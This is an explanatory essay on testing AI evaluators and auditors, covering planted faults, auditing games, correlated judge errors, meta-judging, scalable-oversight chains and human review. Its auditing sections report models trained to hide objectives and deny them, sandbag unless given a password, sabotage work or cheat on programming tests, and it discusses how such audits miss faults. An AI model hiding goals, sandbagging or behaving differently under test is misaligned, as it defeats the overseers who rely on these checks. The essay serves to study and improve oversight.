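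Within those limits, the scheme ends the regress of incentives at the employer, who knows what the report should have said without needing a second inspector. A backcheck has to redo the work to establish the right answer.

### Setting up the test

The employer doesn't have to pay an automated judge a bonus, but can test it the same way, by planting mistakes for it to find. Real mistakes are rare, so planting them lets the employer test the judge on as many as needed.

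The employer starts with an important type of fault for which the correct decision is clear. For example, it might take 100 applicants who clearly hold or lack a required licence and record the wrong decision for each. Someone should then confirm that each recorded decision is wrong, since an applicant who holds the licence may deserve rejection for another reason.

The judge must have no way to recognise the planted cases except by their mistakes. If they all arrive in one batch, or lack a time stamp that real decisions carry, the judge may respond to that instead. So the employer mixes them into ordinary work, together with clean controls, which here are 100 similar applicants with the right decision recorded. The same staff should prepare the planted cases and the controls in the same way.

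Suppose judge A catches 70 of 100 planted mistakes and wrongly flags 1 of 100 controls, while judge B catches 95 and wrongly flags 30. Anyone who counted only the misses would choose B. But if 400 of the screener's 10,000 decisions are wrong, A would flag about 280 mistakes and 96 correct decisions, and B would flag about 380 mistakes and 2,880 correct decisions. At three minutes each, reviewing the flagged decisions would take about 19 hours with A and 163 hours with B. Finding another 100 mistakes may be worth the extra time, but the employer needs both error rates to decide.

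### Auditing games

Researchers have applied the same procedure to whole AI models. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an influential game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this.

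Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, explain how to plant such an objective. They trained an open model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to act on all but five of these biases, and finally to deny having such an objective. The model also acted on the five biases left out, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

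In the original game, four teams investigated the model and three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth had only outside access, so its failure doesn't show whether it needed the weights or the data more. Marks and colleagues had also found that the model sometimes revealed the objective when they asked it to write the user's next message (1.2% of samples) or to continue a text about an assistant behaving oddly (11.4%). Neither method worked on the rebuilt model, although the planted objective was the same.

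People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but software can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an AI agent that found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fixate on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That figure may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop it.

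Another of Anthropic's agents wrote tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the transcripts it selected. Ten faults are too few to measure an auditor precisely, because a score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%.

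In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test of 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four models. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, the models then had different types of training against confessing. An agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

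With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less, and sometimes the agent couldn't use good evidence. For example, in a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

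How testers planted the faults mattered at least as much as which tool they used. Averaged across tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A vendor that advertises an auditor's detection rate should therefore disclose how the testers planted the faults.

### When some of the models are sound

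Every model in AuditBench had a planted fault, and the agent wasn't penalized for wrong guesses, so its success rate doesn't measure how often it would accuse a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that included sound models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained two models to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three sound models harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives. Each sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password, which proved that it had the hidden ability.

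The auditing team had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and accused all three sound models of sandbagging. Calling every model sound would have given three right answers. If the game had contained only the two sandbaggers, the team would have scored one out of two and nobody would have seen the false alarms.

In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved sound models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training on any model that might be sandbagging. It removes the problem without developers having to identify the sandbaggers.

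The auditor did much better in a later game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models, and a researcher with two hours to review the results identified all five correctly. Random guessing would have had a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

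The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but it lost that evidence when it averaged scores and wrote summaries, because the benign models also misbehaved at times. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The game was easier than the one at the UK institute in an important respect, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

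### What an accurate judge responds to

A judge can agree with the labels for the wrong reason. Suppose the employer labels 200 of the screener's written explanations, and 80 of the 100 accurate ones are long, while 80 of the 100 inaccurate ones are short. A judge that accepts long explanations and rejects short ones will be right 80% of the time without comparing any of them with a résumé. The employer could detect this by changing one fact in each accurate explanation to make it false, while keeping the length the same. The judge would give the same verdicts as before, even though these explanations were now inaccurate.

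Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, used controlled edits of this kind to test seven judges across four domains. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits broadened a claim, for example by changing "some" to "all", and others made it firmer, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the formatting, the register or the order of clauses.

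Three human annotators compared each original sentence with its edited version without knowing which was which, and the researchers kept an edit only if a majority agreed that it had the intended effect. They kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to make a claim go further, but only 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless. They discarded every edit meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its meaning, because the annotators couldn't agree that the meaning had stayed the same.

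Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge's verdict stayed the same after a harmless edit (invariance) and how often it changed after a meaningful one (responsiveness, which they call construct sensitivity). To compare the judges fairly, they asked each for a graded score and set the cut-off so that invariance was at least 90%. The judges then averaged 94.5% for invariance and 31.9% for responsiveness. The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56.1%.

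All seven judges detected broader claims more often than firmer ones, and deleting a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time. If the screener wrote that an applicant "lacks the licence" when the evidence supported only "may lack the licence", a judge like these would probably fail to detect the difference. Most of the seven are small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better, but many organisations use cheap models when they have thousands of outputs to grade.

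Invariance and responsiveness are informative only together. A judge that gives every text the same verdict is perfectly invariant, and a judge that answers at random will seem responsive because its verdict will often change after a meaningful edit.

Ordinary label sets can hide this weakness. Chen and colleagues wrote simple programs that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, to predict the preferred answer in pairs from four public label sets. The programs matched 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%. The designers of one set, RewardBench, had tried to stop judges from gaining by favouring long answers. They overcorrected, so always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

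### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planting a fault can leave marks that a natural fault wouldn't. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave a model random web text before and after extra training, then translated the difference in its internal activity into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", even though the text had nothing to do with baking.

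Across 33 such models, an agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. The training probably left marks because all its examples concerned one subject. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the marks, though in some cases it also weakened the planted behaviour.

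Careless planting can also make a fault harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Training them to answer only yes or no had damaged their ability to hold a conversation, so an auditor who asked for reasons might get none. Among 19 other models, a tool that reads words from a model's internal activity recovered more of the planted behaviour from those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

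Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the weights of the altered and original models:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

The planted behaviour is at full strength when q = 1 and absent when q = 0. The tester looks for a value in between that keeps the behaviour but brings the model's knowledge, conversation and internal activity close to the original model's.

The detection rate for real faults can be higher or lower than the rate for planted ones, and the difference can greatly change the estimated number of mistakes. Judge A caught 70% of the planted mistakes, which were about licences and easy to spot. If it accepts 99% of correct decisions and 96% of all decisions, the correction formula gives about 435 mistakes when it also catches 70% of the screener's real mistakes, and 1,579 when it catches only 20% of them.

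The employer can check this roughly with the real mistakes that recruiters find in a random sample. There may be only a dozen, but if judge A catches 2 of them after catching 70 of the 100 planted ones, the difference is very unlikely to be bad luck, which means the planted mistakes were too easy.

The best way to test a method for finding hidden behaviours in AI models is to try it on natural faults that someone else has already found. Kane, Jiao and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). Their method briefly trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. The auditor measures how strongly the behaviour appears after this training, as a share of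 its strength when all the trainable weights can change.

The first test used five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five controls. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two groups, but the new method distinguished the two models in every pair. The next test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Other researchers had discovered this behaviour in a large search for unusual prompts. Their search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the trainable weights were free to change, the false claims about code reached 64% of their full strength and the other two behaviours reached 0%.

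This is encouraging, but the method can test only for behaviours an auditor already suspects. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### When the test becomes a target

Planted faults lose their value once people start preparing for them. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (summer 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco discuss the general problem, which economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their examples include Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. AI models may likewise behave differently when they detect a test.

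Evaluators can also be tuned to the test. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench's models and training data, which helps other researchers but also lets a company tune an auditing agent until it finds the 14 planted behaviours, though it might be no better at finding others. Sheshadri and colleagues partly guarded against this in their own work by developing their tools on only 12 of the 56 models, which covered six of the behaviours.

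Gasser and colleagues think the trap is worse for AI because models adapt during a test without any human involvement. This seems overstated, since a model's weights normally stay fixed during a test. Later versions adapt only if the developer trains on the results or the questions leak into the training data. OpenAI disclosed such a leak for GPT-4, whose training data accidentally included parts of several standard tests.

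They think better tests can't solve the problem permanently, so they propose rules for the tests themselves. Every test should expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Independent reviewers should look for warning signs, such as scores that rise while real-world results don't improve. Regulators should use several measures instead of a single score. For hiring software, these might be accuracy, selection rates for different groups and stability across different kinds of applicants.

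Planted faults are easier to renew than most tests, because the tester can make new ones for every round and keep them secret. Reusing some old ones alongside them shows whether the old set is still a fair test. If a judge catches 90 of 100 faults from last year's set but only 60 of 100 new ones of the same kind and difficulty, its developer has probably tuned it to the old set, and the employer should rely on the lower score. Even new faults can share a giveaway if the same person or program makes them all, so it helps to have someone else devise a batch now and then.

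## Deciding whether another layer of evaluators helps

An evaluator that does well on planted faults will still miss some real ones, so an organisation may want to add a second evaluator. How much the second one helps depends mainly on how many of the same faults it misses.

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, 1,000 of them faulty. An evaluator misses 20% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, so it catches 800 faults, misses 200 and raises 4,950 false alarms. The organisation adds a second evaluator with the same error rates and investigates every output that either one flags. If their mistakes are independent, the second evaluator misses 20% of the 200 faults that the first one missed, leaving 40 undetected.

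If the two evaluators' false alarms are also independent, a sound output has a 90.25% chance of passing both (0.95 × 0.95). Together they therefore flag about 9,650 of the 99,000 sound outputs, nearly twice as many as the old evaluator did alone. The new evaluator raises about 29 false alarms for every extra fault it catches, compared with about six per fault for the old one.

Evaluators often have correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Let m be the share of faults that each evaluator misses, and let r be the correlation between their misses, measured on faulty outputs only. If r is 0, the misses are independent, and if r is 1, both evaluators miss exactly the same faults. It follows from the definition of correlation that

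joint miss rate = m² + r·m(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08, or 0.12. Both evaluators then miss the same 120 faults, and the new one finds 80 that the old one missed, half as many as before.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the same formula for evaluators with different miss rates. It also notes that two evaluators can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone. If one misses 10% of faults and the other 5%, together they miss 0.5% if they are independent and 5% at worst. Knowing both miss rates therefore still leaves a tenfold uncertainty about how many faults the pair will miss.

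A correlation of 0.5 could arise if neither evaluator can detect 111 of the 1,000 faults, perhaps because spotting them requires a document that neither has seen, and each misses a tenth of the other 889 at random. A third evaluator with the same blind spot would find about 8 of the 120 faults that the first two both missed, but adding more evaluators like these would never reduce the number of missed faults below 111.

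The organisation could instead investigate only the outputs that both evaluators flag. If the evaluators' errors are independent, this cuts the false alarms from 4,950 to about 250, but also cuts the faults caught from 800 to 640. The organisation therefore has to decide whether to use the second evaluator to reduce misses or false alarms.

### How much the errors of AI models overlap

Gorbett and colleagues measured r directly by asking 15 open models whether claims were true and looking at which false claims the models accepted. After they removed the models' bias towards saying yes, the average correlation between two models was about 0.25, which would leave 80 faults in the example.

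Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found more overlap among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, counting mistakes of every kind. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

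effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this measure, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the majority vote on this task and better on three others, but identifying the best judge requires labelled cases.

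Some of these mistakes may have been defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the correlation was higher, at 0.44, on a test with a fixed answer key. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

A second copy of the same model helps least. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a 2026 paper on forecasting with language models, found a correlation of 0.68 between copies, which made ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The table applies these correlations to the example, although only the 0.25 comes from misses alone:

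| Correlation | Measured between | Faults both miss | Extra faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (independent evaluators) | 40 | 160 |
| 0.25 | Pairs of open models judging claims | 80 | 120 |
| 0.39 | Nine leading models judging sentences | 102 | 98 |
| 0.68 | Copies of one model | 149 | 51 |
| 1 | (identical misses) | 200 | 0 |

A common precaution is to choose the second judge from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an organisation learns far more from testing the pair it plans to use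 than from checking who made the models. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers.

Accuracy made more difference than independence of errors. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes instead of the two models' written answers, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes made fewer errors than the written answers, though their errors were at least as correlated.

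Some published correlations are less useful for this calculation than they look. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ones. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65 even between developers. But if the human rating of an applicant was too low, all the models that rated the applicant correctly would appear to share an error, which inflates the figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' errors in forecasting yes-or-no events. Three perfect forecasters would also have identical errors, because if they all gave an event a 70% chance, they would all be off by the same amount whether or not it happened.

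Multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty when their answer keys are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

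Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without labels. They show two models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. With the models' bias towards yes removed, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors their answers shared, depending on the dataset. An employer could ask two judges whether an applicant holds a licence and, separately, whether the applicant lacks it. But if both judges misread the licence's name in the same way each time, neither will give contradictory answers, and the check will miss the error.

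### Whether better models share more errors

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. It adjusted for how often accurate models agree simply because both are right. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues found the same trend in a larger collection. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly. On another of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher for more accurate models, even after allowing for developer and size.

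The trend is fairly convincing for models up to early 2025, because two studies found it using different measures. But part of it may come from mistakes in the answer keys. Gorbett and colleagues note that two accurate evaluators will both be marked wrong on a mislabelled item. As models improve, such items probably make up a growing share of their apparent errors, and the models will tend to give the same "wrong" answer on them.

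A pair of evaluators whose errors are more correlated can still miss fewer faults. Out of 1,000 faults, two evaluators that each miss 20%, with a correlation of 0.25, jointly miss 80. Two that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, jointly miss 55. However, adding the second evaluator catches only 45 more faults in the more accurate pair, compared with 120 in the other. Organisations that upgrade their evaluators will therefore probably gain less from each additional one.

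The judge's errors can also overlap with those of the system it grades. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

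### Judges of judges

A second model can grade the first judge's work instead of grading the outputs again. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this approach. A meta-judge typically receives the original task, the system's answer, and the judge's verdict with its reasons. It may score the verdict and discard it if the score is too low, choose the best of several verdicts, or combine them into a new one.

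The survey relies mainly on four studies, whose results are encouraging but limited. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) used several models as meta-judges and kept only the judgments that scored above a threshold. This improved precision, the share of accepted judgments that were correct, by more than 15% on a set of 350. Ma and colleagues (2025) found only modest reductions in judges' tendency to favour an answer because of its position.

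A meta-judge that rechecks only the first evaluator's flags can raise precision, but it can't find more faults. In the example, the first evaluator flags 5,750 outputs, of which 800 are faulty, so 14% of its flags are right. Suppose the meta-judge has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first evaluator's. It then keeps 640 correct flags and about 250 false alarms, which raises precision to 72%. But it also discards 160 correct flags, and it never checks the 200 faulty outputs that the first evaluator missed.

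Wu and colleagues (2025) used meta-judging to train a single model, which answered questions, judged its own answers and then judged those judgments. Its win rate on a standard test rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, although the gains slowed in later rounds. Another language model picks the winners on that test, so the increase partly measures how well the trained model matches an automated judge's preferences.

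Silva and colleagues conclude that layering language models to judge one another has limited value, because the models share biases and meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth". They base this on their assessment of the literature and didn't measure it. The conclusion is plausible, at least when the meta-judge has no more evidence than the judge. Suppose a system rejects an applicant for lacking a licence, and a judge approves the rejection, citing the résumé. If the résumé lists the licence under an old name that neither the judge nor the meta-judge recognises, the judge's reasoning is coherent and the meta-judge will accept it. A program that looks up licence numbers in the official register could catch the mistake.

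Even when the meta-judge has the full résumé, reading the first verdict may influence its own. An organisation that wants to find missed faults should have the second model grade the outputs without seeing the first model's grades. Having the second model review the first model's verdicts makes more sense when the aim is to discard badly argued ones.

### What a poor judge can add

Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that, even though judges overlap so much, an organisation should not keep only the best few if it has labelled cases from which to learn how far to trust each one.

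Suppose faulty and sound outputs are equally common. Judge A is right 70% of the time and judge B only 30%, for both kinds of output, and their errors are independent. Anyone who knows B's error rate can reverse its verdicts and be right 70% of the time. If A calls an output faulty and B calls it sound, both verdicts are evidence of a fault. The probability of a fault is then 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, compared with 70% from A alone.

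This calculation and Li's theorems both assume that the judges' votes are independent once the right answer is fixed. Without that assumption, B could be worthless. If B always gives the opposite of A's verdict, it is still right 30% of the time, but its vote adds no information to A's, and the probability stays at 70%.

Real judges aren't independent, so Li also tested the idea on four sets of labelled comparisons. In the largest panel, using all 174 judges roughly halved the penalty for wrong or unsure probabilities, compared with using only the five most accurate. The advantage remained after Li removed judges from the same families.

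Li's finding seems to contradict Kohli's because the two measured different things. Kohli measured how often the panel's verdict was right, and found that the best judge matched or beat the whole panel and that weighting judges by accuracy barely helped. Li measured how well the panel's stated probabilities matched the truth, and agrees that dropping weak judges can improve raw accuracy. The weak judges are useful because their disagreement marks uncertain cases, which an organisation could send to a person. But they have to be calibrated first, and Li used half of each dataset for that, or more than 900 labelled comparisons for the largest panel. An organisation with only 50 labels can't estimate 174 judges' error rates and will probably do better with a few good judges.

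### Chains of trusted models

Every evaluator discussed so far could judge the outputs reasonably well. Researchers also worry about systems so capable that no person or trusted model can judge their work directly. Some have proposed building up to such systems in steps.

In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of a model. Developers train a new model to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together. The person then works with copies of the new model on harder questions, and the process repeats.

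Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, applies a similar idea to evaluation. Developers train a model on people's judgments of its work, and that model then helps people judge the work of a more capable one. A person who can't assess a long technical report unaided might be able to with one assistant that checks the calculations and another that checks the references. People can evaluate those assistants more easily because their jobs are narrower.

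Both proposals depend on every step working. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how likely that is. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an attacker that tries to get past it, and they rate both on the Elo scale used in chess. If the guard's rating in the game is G and the attacker's is H, the guard wins with probability

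1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and a guard rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. Each model also has a rating for general ability, taken from a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. As general ability increases, a model's rating in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps.

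In a chain, the starting guard oversees a slightly stronger model. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the guard for the next one, and so on up to the target. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the chain's success rate is the product of the rates at each step.

Suppose the target is 400 points above the starting guard in general ability, ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, and guards have a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally able. Overseeing the target directly then has a 50% chance of success. If the guard instead oversees a model halfway between them, which in turn oversees the target, each step has a 76% chance of success, or 58% overall. Three steps give 56% and four give 52%, so two is best. If the game favours neither side, one step gives 9% and two give 6%. Extra steps help only if guards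 have enough of an advantage for the smaller gaps to make up for the additional chances to fail.

Engels and colleagues estimated ratings from four games and calculated the best achievable success rate for a target 400 points above the guard:

| Game | What the guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
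| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than it is because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, while a random guard in the other three games almost never wins. The theoretical guarantees for debate rest on different arguments.

These figures are extrapolations, because Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the results of the chains from the fitted ratings. In the code game, even the strongest attackers got past the weakest guards only about half the time, so the estimate of 10.0% assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the observed results. More capable attackers won more often in that game because their flawed programs were more likely to work, not because they hid the flaw better. The models were also told to deceive,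 and this kind of deception may be easier or harder to detect than deception a model learned in training.

Multiplying the success rates also assumes that the steps are independent, which they might not be. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make the outcome better or worse. The method is more useful than the particular numbers because it shows a developer what to measure before relying on a chain: how fast guards and attackers each improve with general ability, and which side has the advantage when they are equally able.

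### A person as the last layer

As a final check, many organisations have a person review the outputs that the software flags. In the example, reviewing one evaluator's 5,750 flags at three minutes each would take about 290 hours. The reviewer would still not find the 200 faults the evaluator missed, because they are among the 94,250 outputs it did not flag.

People may also defer to the system they are supposed to check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They first estimated the probability that each answer was right. Then they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they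 gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74% without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done at least as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers without checking them. After their research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some took a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Weak points may explain why the list didn't help. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the list's points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

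The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people questioned a weaker model, GPT-3.5, about similar problems. The participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Half of them first read arguments for both answers. This made them defer to the model less and helped them when it was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

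Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Much of the benefit on factual questions may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

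Most of the participants were not experts and the models are now old, so these results don't show that a specialist reviewer is useless. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI support than pairs of radiologists did without it. The freelancers' judgments were also somewhat useful, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. An organisation could therefore send an expert the cases where a reviewer's confidence barely rises. It could also ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's answer or the evaluator's verdict.

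### When to add, replace or stop

Before adding an evaluator, an organisation should test it on faults that the present evaluators miss. It could plant 500 faults, let the present evaluators find what they can, and give the candidate the remaining 100 or so, mixed with sound outputs. If the candidate catches 40 of 100, it would catch about 40% of the faults that now get through, give or take ten percentage points. Even if it catches 80% of faults in general, that figure would overstate how much it adds. The planted faults should be as varied as real ones, or the candidate and the present evaluators may seem to miss fewer of the same faults than they do.

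An extra layer is worth adding if the faults it finds would have cost more than the work it creates. Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour and takes three minutes per flag, so each flag costs $2 to review. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the second evaluator finds 80 more faults and adds about 4,700 false alarms. Reviewing all of these costs around $9,600, or $120 for each extra fault. That is worth paying to catch a wrong drug dose, but not a clumsy sentence in a summary. If the evaluators' errors were independent, the cost would be about $61 per extra fault.

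Replacing the current evaluator is better than adding a second if the replacement alone would miss no more faults than the pair. In this example, an evaluator that missed 12% of faults and wrongly flagged 5% of sound outputs would miss 120 faults, the same number as the pair, and raise about 4,700 fewer false alarms. An organisation should therefore find out what a more accurate evaluator would cost before paying for a second mediocre one.

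An organization should stop adding evaluators of the same kind once they find too few of the remaining faults. A third evaluator with the blind spot described earlier would find about 8 more faults and raise nearly 4,500 more false alarms, at a cost of about $1,100 per fault. If the remaining 112 faults are serious enough to justify that expense, the money should go to a check that uses different evidence, such as an official register, a later outcome or a specialist who reads a sample of the original documents.

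## Checks that do not require trusting the checker

Some answers come with evidence that anyone can check. If a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number and gives the factors 83 and 97, anyone can confirm this with one multiplication, although finding the factors takes a search. The check works even if the program is opaque, error-prone or designed to deceive. When checking an answer is this much easier than finding it, an evaluator doesn't have to trust the system, and other people don't have to trust the evaluator because they can repeat the check themselves.

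### Testing a matrix product

The factors settle the question with certainty. Other answers have a check that can miss an error, but the evaluator can make the probability of a miss as small as they like. The standard example is a test for checking matrix multiplication, devised in the 1970s by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. Multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) makes up most of a neural network's computation.

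By the usual method, multiplying two matrices A and B with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns each takes about a trillion multiplications. Suppose an opaque program returns a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. Freivalds's test has four steps:

1. Once the program has handed over C, choose a column r of 10,000 numbers by tossing a coin for each, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
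3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two resulting columns. If they differ anywhere, C is wrong. If they match, start again with new coin tosses.

Each round takes about 300 million multiplications because it never multiplies two large matrices together. Twenty rounds take about 6 billion, less than a hundredth of the original work.

In a small case, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The true product has rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the program returns 21 instead of 20. With r = (0, 1), the second step gives (10, 20) and the third gives (10, 21), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both steps give (4, 10) and the check misses the error. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error.

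Each round misses an error in C with a probability of at most 1/2. Suppose C is wrong by an amount d in row i and column j. In row i, the gap between the two calculations is d times the j-th coin toss, plus an amount that depends only on the other tosses. Changing the j-th toss from 0 to 1 changes the gap by d, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two values. The probability that 20 rounds all miss the error is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

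Spot checks would be much less likely to catch an error. If one of the 100 million entries in C is wrong, someone who recalculates 299 entries chosen at random has about a 1 in 334,000 chance of finding it.

The odds come from the evaluator's own coin tosses, so they hold for every possible C, including one designed to deceive. They no longer hold if the program has access to the tosses before it answers. In the small case, a program given r = (1, 0) in advance could put any values in the second column and still pass the check.

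### Proofs that a small program can check

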